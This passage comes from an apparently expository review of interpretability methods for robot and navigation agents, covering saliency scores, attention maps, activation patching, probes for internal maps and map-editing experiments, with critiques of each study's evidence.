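3. For each mask $m_k$, replace the hidden cells with a blurred copy of the image and let the policy choose an action $\hat a_k$.
4. Measure the squared change in the action, $\delta_k=\|\hat a_k-a^*\|^2$, and credit it to every hidden cell.
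5. Add up the credits and divide by the expected number of times a cell was hidden:

$$S=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k\,(1-m_k)$$

To save time, the method does this only at intervals and interpolates the maps in between.

Suppose blurring a cup always changes the action by 1 and nothing else in the scene affects it. The cup then scores 1. A patch of wall scores 0.7, because the cup is also hidden in 70% of the images in which the wall is hidden. The ranking is correct, and Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score would not change it, but the wall's raw score is far too high for something that has no influence on the action. With only 100 masks, chance also shifts each score in this example by about 0.07.

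Hiding many cells at once can reveal redundant cues. Suppose either a door or a floor stripe is enough to guide a robot, and random masks hide both in 49% of images. The door and the stripe then each score 0.7, and an irrelevant patch scores 0.49.

About 70% of each test image is blurred, which makes the unfamiliar-input problem worse than in the single-spot method. (The paper also calls 0.3 the masking ratio, which would mean that only 30% is blurred, but its formulas treat 0.3 as the share kept.) Zhang and colleagues justify using the squared change by assuming that the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around one best action. Under that assumption, the squared change is proportional to a standard measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. They acknowledge that this fails when several different movements would be equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the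 left or on the right.

### Influence on irrelevant regions

A second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the share of a map's highest-scoring regions that fall on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Zhang and colleagues included the top regions up to a chosen percentage of the total. The simulator supplied exact outlines, and they counted the arm, the objects involved in the task and the surfaces supporting those objects as relevant.

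$\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on 18 tasks and tested on those and 23 new ones, with five random seeds and 25 attempts per task for each seed. The policy succeeded 59% of the time on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Success was lower where more of the influence fell on irrelevant regions, with a correlation of −0.77.

That figure uses the top 10% of the score, which gave the strongest result of five cut-offs (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20%). The paper describes the others as only slightly weaker, so choosing the best one probably did not create the relationship. A larger concern is that the 205 data points come from only 41 tasks, many of which had the same success rate under every seed, so the number of independent observations is closer to 41.

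The correlation also doesn't show that relying on irrelevant regions causes failure. A policy that has already missed the cup may respond erratically to everything it sees. Tasks with small objects also have more irrelevant area, so even a random map would put more of its top regions there. Comparing the ratio on each task with a random map's ratio would correct for this. To test the causal claim, researchers could train a policy to rely less on the background and check whether it succeeds more often.

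In one example from a task called "close jar", irrelevant regions made up 2% to 15% of the top-scoring area in the wrist camera's image and 24% to 56% in the front camera's, across four kinds of disturbance. This is only one example, but it agrees with Fei and colleagues' finding that the wrist camera makes policies more robust.

### How attention compared

To compare the score with attention, Zhang and colleagues disturbed only the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes by changing their texture, warping them, or hiding random patches. They then checked whether each map changed most when the action changed most. For texture changes, warping and hidden patches, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the score, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. A third map, based on the length of each patch's vector, had the lowest correlations (0.47, 0.33 and 0.40).

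Attention therefore carried information about when the action would change, though less than the score did. This is a respectable result, because the maps came from the last layer of the vision encoder, before the instruction enters, so they could not have reflected what the robot had been told to do or which movement it was choosing. Maps from the backbone or the action expert might have done better or worse.

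The test also favours the score, because the score's map is built from changes in the policy's action under partial blurring, and the test measures whether a map tracks changes in the action under disturbance. The patch disturbance uses the same 7 by 7 grid, the same value of 0.3 and the same blurring. Some advantage is fair, since a faithful map should depend on the action. But a map could pass by changing at the right times while highlighting the wrong places. Moving an object that ranks highly in the map, and checking whether the arm follows it, would test whether the map highlights the right places.

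All these results come from one policy on one set of simulated tasks. Computing the score with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, while the policy chooses an action in 0.079 seconds and this robot makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds. The method is therefore suitable for analysing a failure afterwards, but too slow for monitoring a robot as it moves.

### Replaying one task inside another

Activation patching can test what a policy's internal activity does by changing that activity directly, without blurring the image. Grant and colleagues extended it to whole episodes. They recorded activity in a policy's late layers during one task, then wrote it into the same layers, step by step, while the policy was given a different scene and instruction.

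In $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of cases and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6%. The path-following rate is how often the output resembled the recorded task's actions more than the current task's, excluding near-ties. It was 52.1% for SmolVLA, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 99.8% for X-VLA, though 60% of X-VLA's steps were excluded as near-ties. Random activity of the same strength had no comparable effect.

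The researchers repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected the block-stacking activity, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 attempts despite the instruction to move the toy. Injecting the toy activity when the instruction was to stack blocks worked in 18 of 26 attempts. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording, the arm went to the old place in all 50 attempts and closed on empty air or whatever was there.

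Grant and colleagues conclude from this that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates and therefore fails when someone moves an object. The experiment supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because the injection overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ at every position that encodes movement. This left little of the network in which the new scene could alter the result, so the arm nearly replayed a recorded movement. Without the injection, the same policy went to the moved object. The experiment does show that activity in these late layers specifies a path rather than an object to look for. The evidence that policies rely on remembered positions comes from Fei and colleagues, who moved the objects without altering the network.

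### Where the instruction takes effect

Wulff and Cangelosi made smaller changes in an October 2026 study of $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's robot policy GR00T N1.7. They ran each model on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. The alterations were a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object not in the scene, and no instruction. They then copied activity from the correct run into the altered run, one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured how much closer this brought the predicted movement to the demonstrated one.

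In GR00T, the instruction affected the movement mainly through early layers. The effect followed a repeating pattern that fits the model's design, since the action expert attends to the words only in every fourth layer. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had little more effect in GR00T than using a synonym, which suggests that the noun had little influence.

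The study also measured how much each alteration changed the internal representation, using a score that compares which inputs a layer represents as similar. Alterations with larger causal effects usually changed the representation more. The exception was reversed directions in GR00T, which had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but barely changed the representation. A picture of how much a network's activity changes can therefore miss some of the changes that most affect its output.

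Copying activity layer by layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi also tried attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{altered}})\cdot\nabla_{a_{\text{altered}}}M$$

Here $a$ is a layer's activity in each run and $M$ is the prediction error. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the two runs. If the model instead switches from one movement to another at some threshold, the gradient can be zero on either side of the threshold even though the full swap has a large effect.

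The estimates agreed closely with real patching in GR00T (correlation 0.946) but not in $\pi_{0.5}$ (0.089). For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive in several layers where real patching found a clearly negative effect. Conclusions about $\pi_{0.5}$ are therefore reliable only for the layers that the researchers patched directly. Because the study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, it shows that words influence the movement but not that the robot would go right when told to.

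### Sharp maps and correct answers

People may also use an attention map to decide whether to trust an answer, assuming that a model is more likely to be right when its attention is concentrated in one place. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues tested this in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (May 2026), using three models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For 3,090 questions, they measured how spread out the attention was and how many separate bright areas the map had. The correlations between these two measures and a correct answer were −0.012 and 0.001.

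Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models were using something in those patches. But the neatness of the map did not show whether they were using it well.

Other signals did better. The table shows how well each one separated correct from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

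| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's stated probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the internal activity of one layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but not in a form a viewer could see. The probes were less impressive elsewhere, beating the model's own probability in 7 of 12 comparisons across four question sets and three models.

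Mann and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind the probe's success. Switching off the five most important ones in LLaVA lowered its accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers, while switching off five random neurons changed nothing. In the other two models, switching off ten had almost no effect. A probe can thus be good at flagging answers that may be wrong without explaining them, because the neurons it reads may do little to produce those answers.

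The study measured the shape of the maps but not whether they were bright in the right place, so a sharp map over the wrong object still counted as sharp. The result therefore does not show how much a viewer can learn from where a map is bright.

### Right place, wrong answer

Several examples suggest that a model can attend to the right location and still answer wrongly. In one from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated in a single spot, but it wrongly answered no. The correct answer had been growing stronger in the middle layers before a later layer suppressed it.

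*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed Qwen2.5-VL an Audi logo with five overlapping circles instead of the usual four. The model attended strongly to all five and answered "4". The paper concludes that the model saw the circles but that its knowledge of the brand overrode them. The attention map alone can't establish this, because a model would need to attend to the circles whether it was counting them or recognising the logo. Attention to the opponent's paddle in Pong was ambiguous in the same way.

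*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the evidence needed for an answer even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those regions in the input, without retraining, made the models more accurate, which is good evidence that the attention had located useful information the models were underusing. The original attention map would therefore have been a poor explanation of the wrong answer, even if it accurately showed where the evidence was.

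### Attention in driving systems

In driving, an attention map that highlights the right place could falsely reassure a user when the car is about to make a mistake. Kim and Canny found that most bright areas in their network's maps had no real effect on steering, so they removed those areas from the map shown to the user. Later causal tests of attention in driving seem scarce.

In 2020, Kim and Bansal removed elements from the scene description that their driving model receives and looked at how its attention changed. In some cases it moved to another relevant cue, as one would hope. In others the attention map missed an important cue, for example when the car should have looked both ways before turning right. Kim and Bansal note that either the model had overlooked the cue or the map had failed to show that the model was using it. Adding a car on the side of the junction where the map showed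 no attention would distinguish these explanations, because the model would brake if it was using the cue and drive on if it had overlooked it.

More recent work has tried to improve the maps through training. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) added a penalty that pushes a model's attention towards chosen kinds of objects. The maps then trace those objects clearly, but the paper leaves causal questions to later research. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar penalty to move attention away from words that a model still used, so clear outlines around pedestrians are not evidence that the car would brake for them. An experimenter could test this by deleting a highlighted pedestrian from the simulated road, then a parked car of similar size that the map does not highlight, and comparing how much each deletion changes the braking.

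## Evidence from behaviour and from maps decoded out of memory

An attention map covers only an agent's current input. If a robot turns left towards a charging station behind a wall, an explanation of the turn may have to include the robot's memory of the building. Researchers test whether an agent has a cognitive map by watching what it does when familiar routes change, or by training probes to decode a map from its internal activity.

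### Shortcuts and detours in rats

Tolman's best-known evidence came from the sunburst maze of 1946, which *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes in detail. Rats learned to cross a central platform and follow a long path with several right-angled turns to reach food. Tolman and his colleagues then blocked this path and added 18 straight ones that fanned out from the platform, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns would have had no reason to prefer a path it had never walked, so Tolman concluded that the rats knew where the food was.

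Detour experiments also test this idea. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three routes of increasing length to food, then blocked a stretch that the two shorter routes shared. Most rats went to the longest route without trying the middle one, as if they knew the block had closed both. Duvelle and Grieves note that critics have questioned this experiment's method too.

Simpler strategies can also produce a shortcut. The only light in the room with the sunburst maze was a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have walked towards the lamp. They could also have used path integration, adding up their own movements. A rat that walks 3 m north and then 4 m east to reach food can work out that the food is 5 m from its starting point, about 53° east of north. A rat might also take the right path by repeating a learned response, if the shortcut leaves the platform in roughly the same direction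 as the old route.

None of these strategies fits Tolman's result well. When later researchers moved the lamp, rats rarely followed it. Adding up movements is imprecise, so it should have sent some rats down the paths next to the shortcut, but hardly any of Tolman's rats chose those. More importantly, the result has not held up. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. Rats do take shortcuts in mazes made of tunnels, but according to *Navigation outside of the box*, they mostly use tunnels they have already explored, which is one of Bennett's simpler explanations.

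The shortcut test can also miss knowledge that people have. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* tested people in a virtual sunburst maze. One group took the shortcut more often than the others, but Duvelle and Grieves note that it was no better at pointing to the goal. Some people evidently knew where the goal was and still chose another path.

### A taxi model that couldn't handle detours

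Researchers have run detour tests on neural networks too. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "north-east", and the model learned to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. (A third, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, behaved much like the first.)

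Nearly 100% of the turns these models ranked highest were legal, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

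They therefore tested whether the models treated places consistently. A model that does so should accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. On this *compression* test, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. A consistent model should also accept different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. The random-walk model was almost perfect on this second test, while the shortest-route model did poorly.

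The researchers then tested the model with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Model and replacement turn | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random turn | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
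| Shortest routes, lowest-ranked turn | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random turn | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked turn | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The size of the training set implies that the shortest routes average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of rides would contain at least one. The share of valid rides fell by about the same amount, so a single detour usually made the shortest-route model fail.

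Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a ride required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct rides at the model's error rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true street map.

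### A good map and a lost driver

The reconstructed map describes the model's output, and a model with an accurate internal map could still output wrong turns if it lost track of its location. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the random-walk model's internal activity. They averaged this activity at each intersection over many rides, then checked which average was closest to the activity on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the closest average identified the current intersection correctly at least 90% of the time. They also trained linear probes to predict which intersection a given turn would lead to. The probes were right in 89.2% of cases when tested on starting intersections not seen in training.

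About 57% of the model's rides that left the street map did so after at least 60 turns, with at least 20 still to go. Such states made up 5.4% of the states in the test but only 0.1% of the states in rides like the training data. In these states, the activity that marks the current intersection weakens, and activity associated with other intersections interferes with it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one.

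This explanation also accounts for the compression scores. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the model's activity showed the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In those 94 pairs, the model went wrong later, when the continuations took it into unfamiliar states. The explanation also weakens the comparison with random errors, because mistakes that cluster in certain situations may distort a reconstructed map more than mistakes scattered evenly. Edits to the model's activity suggest that it uses its internal map to choose its turns.

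The original verdict still looks right for the shortest-route model, which handled detours worst. Only 12.7% of its intersections passed the same decoding test, and the probes predicted where a turn would lead in just 23.5% of cases. Yet Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the current intersection in 91% of examples from this model. That figure is an average over examples, so it gives more weight to busy intersections, whereas Beckmann and colleagues scored each intersection separately. The average can therefore be high even if the model represents large parts of the city badly.

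### Agents that navigate without sight

The taxi models learned a single city. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023) asked whether an agent builds a map of a building it has never been in. Their agent moved through 3D scans of real houses. It received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to the start, but no images and no signal when it hit a wall. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° or stop. Its memory was a standard recurrent network with no part designed to hold a map, and that memory was empty at the start of each trip.

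In new houses, the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1% of trips. To measure efficiency, the researchers compared the length $l_i$ of each path with the shortest possible path $d_i$, and counted failed trips as zero:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(l_i,d_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent scored 62.9%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

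The agent needed its memory. Its success rate was almost zero when Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory to the current step, and it kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 m on average. This shows that the agent used information from many steps earlier, but it doesn't show what that information was. It might have been a map or, for instance, a record of which way the agent had gone around each obstacle.

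To look for a map, the researchers trained a separate network to draw the house's floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip, covering only places within 2.5 m of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that was free space in both the drawing and the real plan by the area that was free in either. For example, if a drawing and the real plan each have 60 free squares and share 30, the score is 30/90, or 33%. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memory from an untrained network moved along the same paths.

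The trained memory therefore contained information about the layout that the untrained one did not, or held it in a form that was easier to read. But some of the detail in the drawings came from the drawing network, which had been trained on many houses and could fill in what was likely. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a parallel wall on the other side, as in a corridor, even though the agent may never have touched it.

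### A second agent with the first one's memory

Wijmans and colleagues then gave the first agent's final memory to a second agent of the same design, placed it at the original starting point and trained it to reach the same goal. In new houses, the second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did about as well when travelling from the goal back to the start, so the memory held more than a list of turns to repeat.

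The gap of 22 points overstates what the memory contributed, because the second agent attempted only trips on which the first had succeeded. Leaving out the failures would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66%. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with a blank memory or a memory from an untrained network. Starting with the real memory improved efficiency by 13 points over both.

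The agents couldn't see any landmarks, so the experiment comes close to ruling out landmarks as an explanation. It doesn't rule out adding up movements, since the agents' sensors gave their exact position, which was enough to work out the direction of the goal. But second agents with a blank memory had the same sensors, so the extra 13 points must have come from something the memory held about the house.

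Much of the improvement came from leaving out loops. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% contained at least one loop that ended roughly where it began, and these loops lasted 101 steps on average. The second agent also crossed some ground that the first had not. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first one's, or 0.55 m on the way back. These differences are modest, such as cutting across a room instead of following its walls.

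The decoded floor plan shows that the memory contained information about the layout. The second agent shows that a navigating agent can use the contents of the memory if it is trained to do so. Neither result shows that the first agent used a map to choose its turns. The second agent could also have relied on a record of the useful parts of the route instead of the floor plan that the drawing network extracted.

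It is also unclear whether these findings apply to robots with cameras. For an agent with a depth camera, maps decoded from trained memory overlapped less with the real floor plan than maps decoded from an untrained network (40.1% against 42.9%). On a measure that weights free and blocked space equally, the maps from trained memory scored higher (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents with vision may keep only a sparser record because they can see the details when they need them.

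### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model made by OpenAI. The model received a whole grid as text, including the walls, its position and a goal, and chose one step at a time. It wrote out its reasoning before each step. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells.

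The researchers recorded activity from a middle layer at three formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. Their probe, a small neural network, received this activity and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Running the probe on every cell produced a map.

The probe labelled about 70% to 76% of cells correctly. Its *recall* for the goal (how often it labelled the goal's true cell as the goal) was 83% to 99%, depending on grid size. Its *precision* (the share of cells labelled as the goal that were the goal) was low. For example, a probe that marks the goal's cell and all eight of its neighbours has 100% recall but only 11% precision.

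Arghal and colleagues interpret the blur as a sign that the model represents positions coarsely, but part of it may come from how they trained the probe. A 15 by 15 grid has 225 cells but only one goal, so they repeated the rarer kinds of cell until every kind was equally common in the training data. A probe trained this way will mark a cell as the goal on fairly weak evidence. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even in the largest grids, so the model's activity did indicate roughly where the goal was.

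They also checked the agent's steps against the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of steps were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map, which the researchers take as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. The 57.9% figure needs a baseline, because there are only four possible steps and often more than one is optimal, so moving the agent and goal a cell or two at random would also make many wrong steps look right.

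### Why the map faded after reasoning

After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's activity, moving the emphasis from the layout to choosing a step. Another of their probes supports this, as it predicted the agent's next step correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it. For sequences of five or more steps, predictions were better from activity before the reasoning.

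The drop could occur even if the model still had access to the grid's layout, because a transformer can attend to the text of the prompt at any point and doesn't need to store the whole layout at the few tokens the probe reads. The model may also have chosen a step in its written reasoning by then and only need to copy it, so the layout could have mattered earlier in the reasoning but no longer be needed. Or the information might still be present at those tokens in a form that this kind of probe reads less well.

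If the model used the layout while reasoning, a map decoded earlier could help explain the agent's step, but if it worked out the route in words by rereading the prompt, the decoded map may have played no part. Training new probes on activity throughout the reasoning would show when the layout is easiest to read, but not whether the model uses it. In preliminary tests, editing single layers at the formatting tokens did not change the agent's steps.

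### When the probe does the work

A probe's accuracy can have little to do with how an agent makes decisions. The probe may decode information that the agent never uses, as with the robot policies whose activity revealed the instruction almost perfectly while they did a different task. Or it may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activity. The grid-world results raise this second concern, because the small neural network reached 75.7% accuracy on 11 by 11 grids and a linear probe only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form, but the small neural network may also have computed part of the map itself.

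Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Working on language, they kept the same activity but replaced the real labels with random ones, giving each word the same random label wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

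The same approach works for maps. Suppose a robot visits 100 locations spread over four rooms, and a probe predicts the room from the robot's activity. For the control task, the experimenter gives each location a random room number and uses it on every visit. The results might look like this:

| Probe | Real rooms | Random room numbers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
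| Linear probe | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

The neural network is more accurate, but it does almost as well when the labels are unrelated to the building, so its 97% accuracy could come from memorising 100 locations one by one. The linear probe can memorise far less, so its 90% accuracy is better evidence that the robot's activity groups locations by room.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they probed a language model for parts of speech. Small neural network probes were about as accurate as linear ones but much less selective. The choice of probe also affected conclusions about the model, because probes on the model's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but much less selective.

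Testing on new places also guards against memorising. Beckmann and colleagues did this with their street probes, and Wijmans and colleagues used houses that the drawing network had never seen. But a network that draws floor plans can still learn what houses are generally like and apply that knowledge to a new house.

A selective probe can also be misleading. Suppose an agent's memory keeps each of its movements separately, as $\Delta_1,\Delta_2,\dots,\Delta_T$, and never adds them up. Its position is

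$$p=\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_T$$

A linear probe can learn this sum and decode the agent's position accurately, even though the agent has never computed it. The probe would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks detect a probe that memorises its labels, but not one that does a simple calculation like this.

Comparing the result with an untrained network can help here, because an untrained network also passes on some of its input. Beckmann and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the taxi model's average activity at each one. The probe accounted for about 99% of the variation in both. With a randomly initialised network, it still accounted for 53% and 47%, probably because rides through the same intersection tend to have nearby origins and destinations, which the average activity reflects. Only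 the improvement over the random network is evidence of what the model learned.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

Some researchers look at individual units instead of training a probe. Rats have neurons near the hippocampus called grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help an animal keep track of its position, so finding similar units in an artificial network can look like finding part of a cognitive map.

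In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track a simulated animal's position from its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, which depended on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. The researchers then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes and took shortcuts when new doors opened. Silencing the agent's most grid-like units harmed navigation more than silencing others, which is better evidence that the agent used those units than the patterns themselves are. But the shortcuts may not have come from a map of the maze, and Duvelle and Grieves list this model among those that produce shortcuts by adding up movements.

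Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, disputed the idea that grid-like units arise naturally when a network learns to track position. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had units that resembled grid cells. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop such units. They appeared mainly in networks trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells that were each active around one location and suppressed in a ring further out.

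A calculation shows why the shape matters. Such a cell's activity is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, with widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If both curves have the same total area, the strength of waves with spatial frequency $k$ in this shape is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

This is zero at $k=0$ and largest at

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}}$$

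so the training target favours waves of one particular length, $2\pi/k^*$. Waves of the same length in three directions, 60° apart, add up to a triangular lattice. With $\sigma_1=12$ cm and $\sigma_2^2=2\sigma_1^2$, the wavelength is about 64 cm, and doubling both widths doubles it. A single bell curve has its maximum at $k=0$ and favours no repeating pattern. The researchers' choice of target therefore largely determines both whether a lattice appears and how widely spaced it is.

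Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. Their earlier theory had used this kind of mathematics to predict which targets produce grids. They argued that Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit the theory, because grids emerged reliably where it predicted them and not elsewhere. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this supported their own point, since the networks nearly always learned to track position but almost never developed grids unless researchers had put them in by other means. They also found the theory suggestive in places but neither exact nor complete.

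Both sides accept that the form of the training target matters, and they disagree mainly about what this implies for the brain. The most relevant result for explaining an artificial agent is that thousands of networks tracked position well without grid-like units. An agent may therefore have a map without these units, and if it does have them, they may result from its training target. So Banino and colleagues' case that their agent relied on its grid-like units depends on the silencing experiment, not on how closely the units resembled a rat's grid cells.

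## Evidence from editing an agent's internal map

Silencing part of a network can show that an agent needs that part, but not what the agent uses it for. Editing a decoded map is a more specific test. If a robot steers by the map, changing the charging station's location in its memory should send the robot to the new location, even though the building and the camera images stay the same.

If editing the map makes an agent travel smoothly to a place the experimenter chose in advance, that is much better evidence that the agent uses the map than a drop in performance would be. Almost any damage to a network can make an agent fail, but it would rarely send the agent smoothly to a chosen place.

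### How to edit a map

1. Find the activity that represents the feature, such as the position of a goal or a wall, by training a probe or by looking for units that follow the feature.
2. Choose situations in which the original map and the edited map call for different actions, and write down both predictions. Moving the charging station tells the experimenter nothing if the robot has to leave through the same door either way.
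3. Change only that activity while the agent runs. The experimenter can add the probe's direction for the new value, or copy activity from a run in which the feature really had that value.
4. Repeat the edit at every step if the agent would otherwise restore the old value from its next observation.
5. Count how often the agent does what the edited map predicts.

The result needs controls, because an agent may change course for reasons unrelated to the content of the edit.

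| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Add a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would redirect the agent |
| Make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a wall behind the robot | The agent reacts to any change in its map |
| Copy activity from a run in which the feature has the same value | Copying disrupts the network, or carries other information with it |
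| Vary the strength of the edit | The effect appears only at strengths that never occur in normal use |

The best-known precedent comes from transformers trained on the board game Othello. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found causal representations of the board in these models. An experimenter can change a disc on the represented board and check whether the model then predicts moves that are legal on the changed board.

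### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. It sees an image of the whole maze at every step. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 channels that were active around the location of the cheese. They then set one number in one of these channels to +5.5, leaving the image and the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the number's position in the grid and ignored the real cheese.

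To measure this, they removed the cheese, marked each square in turn and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight there. For a path of $t$ steps, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions:

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If every correct step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. The agent was also harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so its old tendency to head for that corner still affected where it went after the edit.

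The researchers also replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze, so they didn't have to choose an artificial value. In 200 mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The agent's preferred action there changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. A related experiment on 30 mazes added a control with randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares.

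| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

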